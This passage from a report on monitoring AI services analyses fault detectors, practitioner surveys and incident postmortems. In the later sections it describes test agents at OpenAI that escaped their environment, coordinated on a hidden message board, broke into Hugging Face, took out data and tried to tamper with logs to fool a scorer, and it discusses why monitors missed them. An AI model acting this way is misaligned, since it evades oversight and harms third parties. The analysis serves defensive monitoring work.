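2. It examines one metric at a time, starting with those that are most sensitive to faults, such as processor use and signs of network congestion. A small autoencoder trained for that metric removes noise.
3. In each short time window, it adds up the distances between one machine's processed measurements and those of all the others. The machine with the largest total becomes a suspect if that total is unusually high compared with the rest.
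4. If the same machine remains the suspect for 4 minutes, Minder raises an alarm. The system then replaces the machine and restarts the job from a recent saved state. If no machine meets this condition, Minder moves on to the next metric.

Fault detection needs several metrics because no single one reveals every fault. In Deng and colleagues' records, a slowdown in the connection between a machine's components always showed up in the network congestion metric but never in processor use. Memory errors showed up in processor use 80% of the time and in the congestion metric 8.6% of the time.

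Deng and colleagues collected 150 confirmed faults over nine months, from jobs that used from 4 to more than 1,500 machines. They trained the autoencoders on data from the first three months and used the rest for testing. Minder had a precision of 90.4% and a recall of 88.3%. A version based on Mahalanobis distance had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 76.7%.

The 3.6-second reaction time reported for Minder is the time it takes to fetch and process the data. Since a machine must stand out for 4 minutes and Minder runs every 8 minutes, an alarm would normally come about 4 to 12 minutes after the fault becomes visible. That is still much faster than manual diagnosis, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

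Minder's precision may be too high, because the test included only cases in which engineers could confirm the faulty machine. If many of the unconfirmed machines it removed were healthy, its true precision was lower. Faults were also frequent, averaging about two a day. With 180 checks a day, roughly one check in 90 would follow a new fault, a much higher base rate than the one bad session in 10,000 assumed for the coding-agent service.

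Deng and colleagues suggest that the method could work for large-scale serving if the machines behave similarly, but leave this to future work. At the hypothetical service, a product launch would raise the load on all servers together, so comparing them with one another would avoid the false alarms that comparing them with last week would cause. A server with a faulty GPU could still stand out, perhaps because its responses were unusually long. However, the servers would need a similar mix of requests, because one that handled only very long documents would look abnormal even when healthy.

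A faulty model update would affect every server, so none would stand out as an outlier. A detector that compares agents fails for the same reason when all of them change. Minder had this difficulty even when a network switch restarted and disconnected only 32 of 600 machines. It could hardly distinguish the faulty machines from the others because the disruption quickly spread to the rest. Such cases made up less than 1% of faults, and a separate monitor on the switches caught them.

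### What practitioners told NIST

Engineers and other specialists can describe obstacles that incident records leave out. For the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring, shown here with invented examples from the coding-agent service:

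| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sessions in which the code passes its tests |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure deliver a steady service? | Failed tool calls per minute |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | How often customers rewrite the agent's code |
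| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Contacts with hosts that are new to an account |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Customer data kept beyond the legal limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Security flaws that the agent's code spreads to other software |

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model outdated. They wanted performance baselines and deviation thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked how intervening frequently affects drift monitoring. For instance, if the coding-agent company adjusts its model every week in response to alarms, no baseline stays valid for long.

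Confirmed correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, although tests for harmful change, such as that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, depend on them.

Logs are hard to combine when a system's parts run in different places. According to one paper in the review, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Timing errors can cause a graph detector to give wrong results. In the invented log, coder-1 uploads data to filedrop 54 seconds after the handoff from planner-1. If coder-1's clock ran one minute slow, the upload would appear to precede the handoff, and an event-stream model would learn the wrong order.

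Detailed logs also threaten privacy. Even if the logs omit names, the times and details of an agent's actions could help someone identify its user. Combining the data into totals protects users better, but it can hide anomalies. For example, an agent stuck in a loop may barely change the service-wide count of tool calls.

Several participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, particularly for long agent tasks, because it takes computing power and sometimes human reviewers. Some organisations may avoid it for this reason. Alarms are also of little use if nobody has decided who will investigate them, and another participant said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly.

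These remarks show which problems practitioners encounter, but not how common they are or how often monitors fail. Infrastructure monitoring received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers, perhaps because practitioners find it easier or because few infrastructure engineers took part. The open questions listed in *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the study, include how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks.

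### How teams check their agents

Many teams rely heavily on people to evaluate deployed agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated their deployed agents, 74% used human checks, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method.

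Human checks are feasible partly because most of these agents work in short stretches. Among 60 deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some interviewed teams let an agent only suggest actions, which an expert must approve. Requiring approval can prevent harm that a detector would find only after the session ended. It would be harder to do at the hypothetical coding-agent service, which runs a million sessions a day with an average of 30 tool calls each.

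The time until an error becomes visible also varies. A coding agent's work can be compiled and tested immediately. One interviewed team runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. Its errors may become apparent only through a financial loss or a delay for the patient, so the labels needed to monitor it would arrive late.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and experiments that compare two versions of a system.

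The survey is weak evidence of how common these practices are. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through agent-development events, an online course and professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, the true share behind the 74% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates.

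Some interviewed teams already collect the data needed to measure a detector's recall. A language model acting as a judge rates its confidence in each of the agent's responses, and experts review the low-confidence ones along with a random sample of the others. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers a day. Experts review the 500 low-confidence answers and find 100 errors. They also check 200 of the remaining 9,500 and find 2 errors, which suggests about 95 errors among all 9,500. The judge's precision is then 20% (100 of 500), and its recall is about 51% (100 of 195).

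The recall estimate depends on two errors, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 90%. The team would need to combine many days of samples to narrow that range.

Pan and colleagues report no such detection rates. None of the operators in these studies has published the precision of anomaly alarms on the prompts, answers or agent sessions of a live AI service. The closest figure, the 89% from Microsoft's incident records, covers all monitors that reported incidents and doesn't separate anomaly detectors from simple limits on failed calls.

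## Incidents that monitors caught, missed or caught late

Incident reports rarely give such rates, but they can trace a single fault from the first signal to the repair. Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published such reports since September 2025. In each case, there were signs of trouble well before the organisation acted on them.

### Degraded answers at Anthropic

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving layer began to make some of Claude's answers worse, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

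The longest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load balancing change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A separate misconfiguration on 25 August made some servers produce very improbable tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. At about the same time, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

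| Fault | Start | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Compiler bug, Claude Opus 3 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17–18 |

The routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platform. The company's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

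Customers noticed first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of servers or users. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

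The routing error also affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had independently had a constant 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. A separate error series for each account would show such clusters better than a service-wide average.

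We can only infer which live detectors could have caught these faults. A count of short requests on long-input servers might have caught the routing error. It requires no message text and should have risen on 5 August and again on 29 August, but someone would have had to think of tracking it beforehand. A graph detector that learns which kinds of request normally go to which servers might not require anyone to anticipate the error. However, the long-input servers were new, so their legitimate traffic would have looked unusual too.

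Sending enough fixed test prompts could also have revealed the routing error. Suppose Anthropic had sent 500 an hour, each in a new conversation. As in the earlier example, about 336 answers would change on a normal day, with a standard deviation of 18. At 0.8%, the routing error would misdirect 96 test prompts a day. If all 96 answers changed, the day's count would be about five standard deviations above normal. If only one in five changed, the count would be about one standard deviation above normal, and a CUSUM detector with one false alarm a year would take about 12 days to detect the error. At the 16% peak, a single hourly run would probably have been enough.

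An operator could detect the wrong characters by tracking how often the script of an answer doesn't match the language of the prompt. Context matters because Thai characters are normal in a Thai conversation or a translation. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A counter on live answers would also cover faults that start after deployment.

The compiler bug would have been harder to catch, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A test prompt on a lightly loaded machine might have passed every time. A better check would recompute a sample of live requests by an exact method and compare the chosen tokens. Anthropic had worked around a related symptom in December 2024, and the workaround also hid the deeper bug until the August release removed it. A continuing check for the old symptom might have caught the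 bug's return.

Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It still asks users to report bad answers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. The agents reached a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

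Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion from several signals taken together. The company uses a language model to separate real signals in its security telemetry from what it calls "the daily noise".

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and three security tools, and each tool raises a false alarm for a healthy server in 1% of hours. Each tool then produces 240 false alarms a day. If the tools err independently, all three flag the same healthy server in the same hour only about once in 42 days. The true rate would be higher because a software release can set off all three tools at once.

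Detection did not lead to a prompt response. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises its daily counts of the agents' actions:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
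| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, until Hugging Face cut network access |

About two thirds of the actions fell on the weekend. OpenAI's records show that the agents first read internal data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on the Saturday. Their last action came at 14:14 UTC on the Monday. If the first useful signal came at or after the time of that first read, the delay between signal and cut-off was at most about 58 hours.

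Accounts differ on what went wrong in between. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a blog post for a company that sells security tests, writes that the system combined the signals correctly but did not raise the alert's severity or page the staff on call. According to noze, the system never correlated the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure says that correlating the signals exposed the compromise, which fits Hatagale's version better, but it doesn't say when this happened. Hatagale and noze agree that the severity rating was too low.

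Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes, on any day of the week. That change alone would not have helped here, because the system had rated this alert too low. The rating also needs to change, for example by raising the severity when several independent tools flag the same server.

The published details suggest that a graph detector could have found the intrusion sooner, though Hugging Face does not say so. A server that only processes data sets should contact few internal services. When it starts to contact the systems that manage other servers, the new links are structural anomalies. Volume across the whole platform would have been a weaker clue, because even on the Saturday the agents averaged only about five actions a minute. That rate would probably be unnoticeable in the platform's total traffic but could stand out on a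 single server.

Failed requests could have been another signal. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. According to Hatagale, only 56 of the actions, about 0.3%, took data out. A detector that looked only for data theft would have had few events to detect, while a count of denied requests per account might have risen much earlier.

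Detection was harder than the attack record suggests, because Hugging Face recovered much of that record afterwards from logs the agents had left on an outside machine. Its own monitors never had the full sequence. Hatagale suggests that defenders replay the recorded actions against their own detectors and note the action at which each raises an alarm. This would measure detection delay, and checking whether the same detectors flag legitimate jobs would measure false alarms, though the results would cover only one attack.

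Hugging Face also used language models in the investigation, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours when it would normally have needed days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The refusals came after the original alarm, but a monitor that depends on a hosted model could fail in the same way during an attack.

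### Earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI received alerts about its agents' activity before the agents reached Hugging Face. It was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities. These were internal tests with some safeguards switched off, so the case provides little direct evidence about monitoring a public service.

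The agents were supposed to work separately. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The board was on an internal server that OpenAI had set up to supply the agents with software packages.

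In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes three alerts. The last column counts from 11 July, when the agents first read data from Hugging Face's production servers:

| Date | Signal | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to the test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
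| 5 July | A monitor raised an alert after the agents' traffic had overloaded the package server | Responders found a deeper compromise, took the server offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym tests | 8 days after |

An even earlier sign came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. On 8 July, agents created a new board on the rebuilt server.

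The alert of 19 July did not reveal the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because the intruders had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

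The June alert was correct, but staff judged it harmless. Scanning a network is close to what agents are supposed to do in a hacking test, so the dangerous behaviour looked normal. A detector trained on earlier tests could also have treated it as normal. The first known case of an agent writing a file to the package server was on 20 April, so a 90-day baseline at the end of June would already have included two months of such activity.

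The operator could probably have found the message board sooner with a simple rule. The agents needed the server only to fetch packages, so the operator could have counted every change they made to it and expected almost none. There were instead more than 70,000 messages and files in about a week, or roughly 10,000 a day. The count would have had to include all changes to the server, because the notes on the rebuilt server were not ordinary files and a count of uploaded files could have missed them.

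A graph of who contacted what would have helped less. Every agent had a legitimate reason to contact the package server, so all of them were already two steps apart in the graph, and the message board connected no new pairs of nodes. The graph would have needed separate links for reading and writing, or a direct link whenever one agent read something another had written. About 58% of the agents joined the attack, so detectors that compare agents with one another would also have been less reliable once the participants were the majority.

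All three alerts involved the same package server or its access roles, so a system that grouped alerts by shared server might also have shown staff in July that the June problem had continued.

OpenAI later used language models to review the written reasoning of agents from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed fairly constant, so a time series that counted every case equally would have shown little change.

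Some tasks were also much riskier than others. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An operator could track agents on unsolved tasks separately, because a change there would show up sooner than in an average over all tasks.

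The reports also show why monitors need logs that agents can't alter. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the test's scorer. OpenAI found similar attempts but says none of those it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately read.

### OpenAI's new rules for responding

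OpenAI has since expanded its use of models that monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

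OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the tools in place at the time had raised alerts 14 and 6 days before the breach, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than earlier detection. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so under that rule they would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe.

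How disruptive the rule is depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If a laboratory runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly pages staff for one in 1,000, staff would get ten false pages a day. Each could interrupt an experiment unless staff cleared it within half an hour.

OpenAI's claim about the current monitor also rests on hindsight. The company expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and improved its review methods knowing how the agents had behaved. A monitor that detects those agents may still miss different ones. A fairer test would use incidents its developers had not studied, along with many normal sessions.

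### How far case reports can be trusted

Organisations choose which incidents to describe. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much detail about its infrastructure, but did so here because the faults were unusually broad and complex. OpenAI published its report after another company disclosed the attack. Faults that a monitor caught within minutes, or that nobody ever noticed, are less likely to lead to a long public report, so a collection of such reports can't show what share of faults monitors catch.

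The incidents are also largely self-reported, and the wording can soften a failure. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios says more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

Outside investigators checked only part of the account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked for the review and limited it to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fall outside that period. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Those conclusions concern the agents' behaviour, not how staff handled the alerts.

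The lack of data on false alarms is the largest gap for anyone choosing a detector. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff received in June. Letting the test continue looks careless if the scanning alert was one of three that month, but is easier to understand if it was one of 3,000 and nearly all the others were harmless. In the latter case, a policy of stopping every test would have interrupted a lot of harmless work. Anthropic doesn't say how often complaints had previously risen for no technical reason, so an outsider can't calculate how often a lower threshold for investigating complaints would have wasted engineers' time.

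METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data. Those researchers would also need the alerts that staff dismissed to estimate the monitors' precision, and a random sample of sessions that raised no alert to estimate their recall.
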